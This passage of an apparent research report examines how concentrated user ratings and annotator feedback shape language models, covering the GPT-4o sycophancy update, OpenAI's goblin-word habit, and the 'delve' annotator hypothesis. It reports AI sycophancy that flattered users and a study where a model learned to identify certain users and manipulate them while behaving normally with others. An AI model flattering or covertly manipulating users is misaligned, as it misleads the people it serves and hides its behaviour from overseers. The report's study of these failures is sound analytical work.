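| 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

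The satisfaction rate is 2,000 out of 2,500, or 80%. Averaging each rater's own rate instead gives about 45%. The 50 frequent raters are 5% of the users but supplied 80% of the ratings. Although 550 people took part, the effective number of raters is about 78.

Neither figure covers all 1,000 users, because 450 of them gave no ratings. The average for all users could be anywhere from about 25%, if none of those 450 were satisfied, to about 70%, if all of them were. More ratings from the same 550 people would not narrow that range.

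The satisfaction rate can rise while most raters become less satisfied. Suppose an update raises the frequent raters' rate from 90% to 95% and lowers the occasional raters' rate from 40% to 30%. The overall rate rises from 80% to 82%, but the average rate per rater falls from 45% to 36%. Developers usually test updates with an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, but frequent raters still give most of the ratings in each.

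The average per rater is not always the better measure, since someone who uses a chatbot all day may know its faults better than someone who rated it once. But a large gap between the two averages shows that frequent and occasional raters disagree.

### How few users give ratings

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's coding chatbot over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most a third of the developers rated any exchanges.

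Some of the others may have been dissatisfied. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in the developers' messages, and it classed about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. These percentages do not measure the satisfaction rate, because people have more reason to write back when an answer fails.

Users of BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta launched in 2022, were more active. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one rating. About 2% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and about 2% a thumbs-down. The ratings were somewhat informative, since crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked messages good, compared with 82% of the unrated ones. But the crowdworkers also approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

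*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 23 said they rated responses every time they used ChatGPT and another 92 said they did so most times. If these answers are accurate, about a fifth of the respondents probably supplied most of the group's ratings, but people may overestimate how often they give ratings.

Public voting records are better evidence of how unevenly people contribute. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so several people in the same office could count as one voter.

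In the same month and for the same pair of models, people who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to say that both answers were bad. A satisfaction score could therefore depend on whether it is averaged by vote or by voter.

Users' standards also rose over time. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by about 1.7 percentage points a month, and the growth was almost the same without the most active 1% of voters. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A falling satisfaction rate may therefore mean that users have become more demanding, which affects direct comparisons between two models less.

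The pattern is similar on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X where users rate notes that add context to posts. X publishes every rating, and the most active 1% of raters supplied 23% of them, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that the most active raters were also more politically polarised. In simulations with X's own scoring software, whether a note was published often depended on a few dozen of these raters. Chatbot ratings concern different material, and a developer may process them differently, but the study shows that frequent raters can differ from everyone else in ways that affect the outcome.

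Summary statistics can make participation look more even than it is. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes by 8,096 people on AI-generated 3D models, with a median of 8 votes each. Only 3.7% cast more than 50, which the paper takes as evidence against concentration among a few "super voters". But based on the published figures, those roughly 300 people could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of all votes. The share of votes cast by the most active voters, or an HHI, would show how concentrated the voting was.

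### Acceptance rates in coding assistants

Acceptance rates avoid one problem with ratings, because programmers produce the data simply by working. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found that programmers who accepted more suggestions tended to report being more productive, and that adding other usage measures improved the prediction of reported productivity only slightly. Survey respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot's users as a whole.

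*Reading Between the Lines* (2022), which shares its main title with Nam and colleagues' paper, reports that 21 programmers accepted 34.0% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed them. Averaging their individual rates gives 36.5%. Neither average shows that the individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%. In a product with thousands of users, the two averages could be much further apart if the heaviest users also accept an unusually high share of suggestions. Neither average counts people after they switch the tool off in frustration.

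The result also depends on what counts as showing or accepting a suggestion. Meta reported an acceptance rate of 22% for its CodeCompose tool in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), based on 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 engineers. It counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, to make sure the engineer had a chance to read them. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) gives a rate of 66% for another tool, which falls to 49% if suggestions that users accepted and then heavily edited are not counted as accepted.

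Whether a new model raises or lowers a measure of user acceptance can depend on the software around it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a candidate model that increased dismissed suggestions per user by 12%. When the developers tested the same model with four changes to the editor software, dismissals fell by 10%.

### Ratings can reward harmful answers

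A high satisfaction rate does not show that a model served its users well, even if everyone rates equally often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in other ways, which they often regretted.

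A model can also learn to treat a few users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 study of simulated users, trained a small Llama model on feedback in which only 2% of users rewarded manipulative answers. The model learned to recognise those users from earlier messages and manipulate them, while behaving normally with most others. If a deployed model did this, the average satisfaction rate would hardly change, and any change would probably be an increase.

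### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. That April, OpenAI combined several changes into one update, including new ways to incorporate user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

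A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the user signal, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the user signal's weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the optimal model's share of candid answers would fall from 98% to 12%.

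OpenAI did not state its actual weights or explain how it converted ratings into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict the ratings. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings always wrote the prompt themselves, whereas paid annotators often judge answers to someone else's prompt.

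OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

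According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users in the A/B test responded positively.

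OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams also concluded that they gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without the new signal. It is therefore unknown how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

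The restored version dated from late March, before the update that added the new signal, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Something besides the new signal may have contributed, or OpenAI may already have been using ratings in another way.

### Why the A/B test missed the problem

Training pushed the model towards responses that users would rate highly, and the A/B test then checked whether users liked its responses. If training changes the weight of one kind of signal, the change can easily pass a test that relies on the same kind of signal. Test accuracy has a similar weakness when the same annotators dominate both the training and test data.

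Meta's work with heart reactions is a more controlled example. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three models that differed only in how much weight the heart score had received in training. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%. A developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen the model with a weight of 0.3.

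But the third model's average helpfulness score was 1.28, compared with 1.53 for the model trained without hearts, according to a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. If that gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the third model's answer only about 44% of the time. Its responses were also about four times as likely to contain "bye", and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data.

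The significance test also treated each prompt as independent, although one person could send many. With a million prompts per model, the smaller increase means about 1,097 hearts instead of 1,000, which is barely statistically significant. If everyone who gave hearts gave two, the design effect would be about 2 and this increase would no longer be significant. The larger increase would remain significant unless the design effect exceeded about 9.

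### A signal's weight and a user's share

The GPT-4o incident is evidence about the influence of a reward signal, not about how concentrated influence is among people. It also does not show that influence became more concentrated among signals. In the made-up calculation, raising the user signal's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the model more flattering, but it also makes the two weights more equal, so the effective number of signals rises from about 1.5 to 1.9.

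OpenAI published no breakdown of the ratings by user, so most of the thumbs-up clicks may have come from a few enthusiasts, or from millions of people who each slightly preferred agreeable answers. Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up at all. OpenAI's later investigation of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins gave shares by personality setting, not by person.

Either explanation would fit the good A/B results. To distinguish between them, OpenAI could recalculate the A/B satisfaction rates with each rater counted equally, then retrain the reward model with a cap on each user's ratings. If the new version's advantage or the reward model's bias toward flattery largely disappeared, frequent raters would be the likely cause. If both remained, the preference for flattery was probably widespread among users.

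## Tracing a model's habit back to one source

OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal for GPT-4o's flattery but published no test of that signal alone. A year later, in April 2026, it explained how it had traced a more trivial habit to the training of one optional personality setting. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers on unrelated subjects, usually as metaphors.

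### From a rise to a setting

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. Mentions could have risen from 4 to 11 per million responses, or from 4,000 to 11,000. The comparison also does not identify a cause, because a new model differs from the previous one in many ways.

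The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own written style instructions. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

Some invented totals that match these percentages make them easier to interpret:

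| Personality | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| All others | 975,000 | 1,000 | 1.03 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

Nerdy's share of the mentions was about 27 times its share of the responses (66.7/2.5). This over-representation ratio compares Nerdy with an average that includes Nerdy. Nerdy's mention rate was about 78 times the rate in all other responses (80/1.03). This second ratio is better for comparing settings of different sizes, because the first has a ceiling that depends on size. For a setting with 2.5% of responses, the first ratio can't exceed 40, even if that setting accounts for every mention.

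Neither ratio shows why the mentions were so common there. OpenAI accepts that the instructions, which encouraged playful language, were part of the reason. People who chose the setting may also have asked about fantasy games more often. An auditor could rule out the second possibility by asking the model the same questions under every personality.

### The reward behind the setting

OpenAI next looked for a cause in the training process. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

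Comparing answers to the same task largely removes the effect of the topic. A question about a fantasy game might lead to many answers that mention goblins, but that would not explain why those answers scored higher than other answers to the same question.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the score difference was. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have favoured the creature words. With a neutral signal, each dataset would be equally likely to go either way, and 16 or more out of 21 would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time. With 20 such signals, there would be a 23% chance of at least one result this extreme. But the usage data had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI had a reason to suspect this signal, and coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

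It is less clear whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a playful style that often included them. Training would produce more goblins in both cases, but the remedy might differ. A signal that rewards playful metaphors could lead the model to overuse another creature once "goblin" is gone, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too. One could test this by scoring each answer twice, replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word the second time.

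*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) raises the same concern about the "not X but Y" construction that language models overuse. The paper found that open reward models and the human raters in open preference data both favour it, and conjectures that if only the phrase were corrected, models would use another form for the same function.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

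OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Suppose both rates quadrupled to reach the levels in the table. With the instructions, mentions would have risen from 20 to 80 per 1,000 responses, and without them from about 0.26 to 1.03. Most users would hardly notice the second increase.

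Such transfer is plausible because the same parameters produce the answers in both conditions. OpenAI concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. This caution is justified because something else in the same training run could have raised both rates.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined how training a model towards one trait changes its other traits, which differs from a trait spreading from one setting to another. In Qwen3.5-9B, much of the change did not depend on which trait the researchers had targeted. The drift from training that targeted no particular trait had a correlation of 0.58 with the side effects of imitating examples of a trait. OpenAI could test for such drift with a second training run that was identical except for the Nerdy reward.

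The same paper found that side effects are only partly symmetric. When models learned from examples, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of B on A. Training a model to mention goblins and checking whether it became nerdier would therefore be a poor substitute for the second run.

### Why the 66.7% is not the share caused by the reward

If the Nerdy reward multiplied the rate of goblin mentions by k, the share of mentions that would be absent without it is

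1 − 1/k

If k is 4, the reward caused 75% of the mentions, or 2,250 of the 3,000 in the invented example. Of these, 1,500 were in Nerdy responses and 750 were elsewhere. The other 500 Nerdy mentions would have happened anyway, perhaps because the model was instructed to be playful or the user had asked about goblins.

The 66.7% figure therefore includes some mentions that the reward did not cause and leaves out others that it did. These errors may not cancel out. If k were 1.5, the reward would account for 33% of mentions, and if k were 10, it would account for 90%, but the Nerdy setting would contain 66.7% of them either way. The formula assumes that the reward caused the whole increase, and it uses a single k because the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI did not state a value for k.

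The 66.7% figure describes only where goblin mentions appeared, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality "drove" that share of them.

### How the habit survived in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. In the invented example, if the 25,000 Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at the same rate as the others, the total would fall from 3,000 to about 1,026. But retiring the setting did not retrain the model, so its other responses would mention goblins as often as before.

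GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing a model's answers as training examples. Training rewards some answers that contain the tic, so the model uses it more often. Some of those answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples and found many with "goblin" or "gremlin". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so counting all creature words would have overstated the problem.

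Such a loop could work quickly. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers mention goblins. The developer generates two answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the higher reward, and trains the next model to imitate the kept answers. If answers with goblins always get the higher reward, their share nearly doubles each round and exceeds 3% after five. If the developer then removes the reward and keeps one of the two answers at random, the share stays at about 3%, because the model is now trained on examples that mention goblins at that rate. Real training is less tidy, but removing the original cause of a habit need not undo its effect.

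OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction. The instruction discourages the habit in one product but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

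OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out examples with creature words. Doing both is sensible because either could sustain the habit alone, just as either Firm X or Firm Y could sustain the preference for short answers. But if a later model mentions fewer goblins, the drop will not show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused examples. Separating their effects would take four training runs: one with both sources, one with neither, and one with each alone.

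### What outsiders could see

People outside OpenAI had neither the usage data nor the reward scores. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, described about an hour of tests on five GPT-5 models. One prompt asked what the model would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in 1 of 10 answers, and the three later models never did. The post took the results as evidence against human-feedback training as the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes triggered the habit.

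That conclusion was reasonable but relied on very few responses. If a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary responses, a sample of ten has about a 1% chance of containing a mention, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The guess about personas was partly right, since the habit was strongest under one personality.

### The "delve" hypothesis

A better-known theory traces ChatGPT's notorious use of the word "delve" to human annotators instead of a reward signal. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarises this theory, which comes from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often hire annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, so the annotators may have taught the models to prefer words they use themselves.

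Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first established that the habit was real. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 without an obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024, and appeared 183 times per million in abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the study.

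They then compared varieties of English around the world and found no evidence that the 21 words were especially common in any of them. This is only weak evidence against Hern's theory, because the collections for most varieties contain about a million words each. In the larger collections of abstracts, news and Wikipedia text they checked, "delve" appeared only about one to four times per million words. Even if one country used the word twice as often as another, the difference would be only a few uses.

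The comparison of two Llama 2 models was more suggestive. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to the chat version, which had undergone fine-tuning and RLHF, but slightly less predictable to the base version. The later training probably contributed to this difference, but the test could not separate the effects of RLHF from those of fine-tuning, or the effects of the 21 words from those of other features of AI writing.

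Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words such as "delve". Overall, participants had no significant preference. When "delve" or a related form appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words about 58% of the time. Some may already have associated "delve" with AI. ChatGPT had also written the abstracts with instructions to include certain words, which may have made them worse.

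### A second experiment with annotators

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design. They had the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts and compared the vocabulary. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-trained version used it 51.4 times. They then generated many versions of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which the two versions were about the same length but one had far more of the words that the instruction-trained model favoured.

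They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Training can magnify even a slight preference like this. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to produce either version, odds of 52.4 to 47.6 in the ratings would become about 2.6 to 1 in the optimal model.

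Juzek and Ward's result is less certain than it looks, because their significance test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested its average against zero when the relevant comparison is 50%. The regression's published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, twice what 4,039 independent ratings would give, which means a design effect of about 4. The preference is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could plausibly be chance.

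Even if the preference is real, the experiment does not support Hern's theory in particular. Juzek and Ward removed every version containing "delve" or another of the 21 words, to avoid a backlash against familiar AI vocabulary. They also recruited nobody from wealthier countries for comparison, so they could not tell whether participants' location mattered. They name age, dialect and the task itself as other possible explanations. For instance, a hurried annotator in any country might treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality. When the richer version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, although no word had increased more in the model's writing.

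Later papers disagree about how much Juzek and Ward established. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) notes that they stopped short of identifying RLHF as the source. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites them as concluding that RLHF is the most likely source. Even the stronger claim concerns RLHF in general, not annotators from a particular country.

### Comparing models before and after a workforce changed

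Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the role of Nigerian annotators more directly. Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers' access to its Remotasks platform in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 eight months before the cutoff and Llama 3.1 four months after it, so Nigerian annotators may have helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. Chooi compared the frequencies of particular pairs of adjacent words in each model's output with their frequencies in samples of Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

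Both base models were closer to the Nigerian sample by 0.0149. After further training, the gap was 0.0182 for Llama 2 and 0.0133 for Llama 3.1. The difference is in the direction that Hern's theory predicts, but it is tiny. Llama 2 also moved away from both samples during this training, and its gap grew only because it moved further from the American sample than from the Nigerian one.

Chooi had too few cases of "delve" itself to draw a conclusion. The number of word pairs containing it rose from 1 to 7 in Llama 2's output and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1's, even though Llama 3.1 supposedly had no Nigerian annotators.

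The comparison also assumes that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers, which Chooi considers highly likely but does not document. Kenyan and Pakistani workers lost access at the same time. Meta may have changed other parts of its training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American samples may differ in subject matter as well as dialect.

### What a sound attribution needs

The two cases suggest four kinds of evidence:

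| Evidence | Goblins and the Nerdy reward | "Delve" and annotators' countries |
|---|---|---|
| Localised pattern | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses | No records linking the word to particular annotators |
| Mechanism | Reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Uncertain preference for related words; "delve" itself did worse |
| Test of spread | Mentions rose in step with and without the prompt | None |
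| Removal | OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples, but published no controlled comparison | Llama comparison with many other differences |

Finding a habit only in certain settings narrows the search for its source, but the pattern can also reflect who uses those settings or what their instructions say. Finding a mechanism shows that the suspected source pushes the model toward the habit. If the habit appears where that source was never applied, researchers also need to test whether the source's effect spreads there. In the case of "delve", Juzek and Ward suspect that annotators judged other kinds of academic writing and that their preferences carried over to scientific abstracts, but nobody has tested this.

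Removing a source gives the most direct evidence of its effect because it shows what happens without it. Any reused outputs that carry the source's effect must be removed too. Retiring a personality or telling a model to avoid a word is not enough. Watching a habit grow during training is also no substitute for removal. *Not X, but When* (2026) followed a Mandarin writing tic through successive versions of open models and found that it became more frequent, but the authors acknowledge that this does not establish which stage or data caused the increase.

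For "delve", Chooi proposes training copies of one base model in the same way on feedback from different English-speaking populations. Researchers would need many comparisons from each population. PRISM covers 75 countries but averages only about 107 conversations per country, probably too few to detect a preference for one rare word.

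## Auditing concentration over time

OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it worked out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Auditing feedback at every training round gives a developer a better chance of noticing that a model depends on one source before the effects carry over to the next model. No standard audit of this kind exists, so the procedure below is an illustration built from established methods.

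### What to record

Every measure of concentration depends on the developer's log. For each judgment, the log should include:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous code for the source | To add up one person's judgments without storing a name |
| Supplying firm | To see when one business decision replaces many annotators |
| Guideline version | To tell a change in instructions from a change in taste |
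| Weight of the reward signal | To see how much the judgment counted in training |
| New or reused | To avoid counting old judgments as new ones |
| Date and topic | To find sudden changes, and topics that depend on one person |

A score's influence on the total depends on how much the score varies as well as on its weight. Suppose a developer gives a weight of 0.7 to a score based on annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a score based on users' ratings. If the first score typically differs by 1 point between two answers and the second by 5 points, the annotators' score changes the total by 0.7, while the users' score changes it by 1.5 despite its lower weight. The log should therefore also record how much each score varies.

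The "new or reused" field should cover model answers as well as human judgments. A log of only new feedback would not have included the reused answers that helped carry the goblin habit into GPT-5.5.

### One round of the audit

The auditor first calculates the share of labels that each person and each firm supplied, overall and for each topic. The topic figures would reveal a specialist like annotator P, whose overall share was only 2%. The auditor then estimates how much each person and firm influenced a few results that the developer chose before training, such as average answer length.

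Next, annotators who supplied no training data judge answers from both the new model and the previous one. Using the same panel for both separates a change in the model from a change in the judges, because if this year's panel is harder to please, it will rate both models lower.

The auditor runs removal tests last because they take the most computation. Each test retrains the reward model without one source, chosen because it has the most labels, has the most estimated influence, or supplied most of the labels on a topic. A model that loses 40% of its data may change no matter who supplied it, so the auditor also retrains the model without an equal number of random records for comparison. If each version is trained three times, testing five sources takes 33 runs, with 15 for the source removals, 15 for the matching random removals and 3 on the full data.

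Finally, the auditor compares the figures with those from the previous round. The comparison should include counts as well as shares, because a contributor's share can rise even if they do no more work. For example, 1,000 comparisons are 10% of a batch of 10,000 but 20% of a batch of 5,000.

### Recent and pooled shares

Suppose a developer collects four batches of equal size in a year, and one contributor supplies 5% of the first, 10% of the second, 20% of the third and 40% of the fourth. Everyone else supplies a tiny share.

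| Quarter | Share of latest batch | Pooled share so far | Effective number of people, latest batch | Effective number, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% | 100 | 178 |
| 3 | 20% | 11.7% | 25 | 73 |
| 4 | 40% | 18.75% | 6 | 28 |

If the developer investigates whenever one person's share reaches 20%, the share of the latest batch triggers an investigation in the third quarter. The pooled share is still under 20% at the end of the year. If the contributor supplies 40% again in the fifth quarter, the pooled share reaches 23%, so a developer who tracks only that share starts investigating two quarters late.

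Looking only at the latest batch can also mislead. If the same four shares came in the opposite order, the latest would be only 5%, but that person would still have provided 18.75% of the labels for a model trained on all four batches.

The pooled share is more relevant if the developer retrains from scratch on everything it has collected. If the developer continues training the previous model on new data only, the latest share matters more, although the model may retain much of what it learned from older batches. The pooled share also depends on batch sizes, and would be 33% if the fourth batch were ten times as large as each of the others.

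### False alarms

Label shares have no sampling error if the log is complete and correctly identifies each person, but influence estimates vary between training runs.

An auditor who runs many checks will raise many false alarms. Suppose the auditor checks 200 annotators' influence on 10 results each, and 20 of these 2,000 checks involve a real effect. If each check detects a real effect 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the auditor flags about 16 real effects and 99 false ones. Repeating only the flagged checks with new training runs leaves about 13 real effects and 5 false ones. This makes the list much more reliable, but the audit now misses about 7 of the 20 real effects.

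Some alarms correctly detect a harmless rise in concentration. A developer that adds Indonesian to its product may rely on one small firm for a while, and that firm's share of the feedback will jump. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, not to automatically removing the contributor's work.

### Test questions and repeated questions

An annotator's share of the feedback does not show whether they judged carefully. The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons, but this works badly when reasonable people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats an annotator as considering some comparisons carefully and guessing on the rest.

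Suppose that on every comparison, careful annotators and the expert each independently have a 60% chance of choosing response A. A careful annotator would agree with the expert 52% of the time. An annotator who guessed on a fifth of the comparisons would agree 51.6% of the time, so telling the two apart would take an impractical number of checks.

Although real datasets also contain easier comparisons, an ideal test would still need 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator for three of the four datasets that *How Humans Help LLMs* examined. If a company had experts inspect several hundred of each person's 1,000 weekly labels, it might as well hire those experts to do the labelling.

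The paper instead proposes giving annotators some of the same comparisons twice. If a careful annotator repeats their earlier choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons would repeat theirs only 86% of the time. By a rough calculation, about 110 repeated comparisons would distinguish the two, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

However, annotators can be consistent and still have poor judgment. One who always chooses the longer answer would pass a consistency check perfectly, as would an attacker who always rewards the same false claim.

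Another option is to hide test questions among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest. They find candidates by picking the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

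They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to choose the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine comparisons, including two test questions, and could earn a bonus worth half their base pay for getting both right. For half of the participants, the test questions looked like the others. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular response.

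| Test questions | Accuracy on other questions if passed | Accuracy if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, but the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance, since its standard error would be at least 5 points even if every judgment were independent. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show how well the method predicts careful work on less clear-cut questions.

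A bonus for passing also gives annotators a reason to aim just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues show that this makes extra test questions less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. Under their assumptions, increasing the test from 100 to 400 questions reduces the bound on the company's loss from not observing effort by only slightly more than half. Paying in proportion to the test score works better in theory. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, the loss is then inversely proportional to the number of questions, so quadrupling them would cut it to about a quarter.

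The questions used to test annotators can increase concentration. If a reward model picks the questions, people who agree with the annotators behind that model are more likely to pass. Using only questions with clear answers reduces this risk. An auditor should still recalculate each annotator's share after a developer dismisses people who fail, because the remaining annotators will each supply more of the work.

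### When the same annotator's judgments change

A person's judgments can shift while their share of the feedback stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to look for one such shift in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may lead annotators to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

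Their calculation shows why a small shift could matter. Suppose annotators make 20% of judgments under stress, and stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The average chance then rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%, which creates a score gap of about 0.12. With β at 0.1 and an even starting point, the optimal language model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

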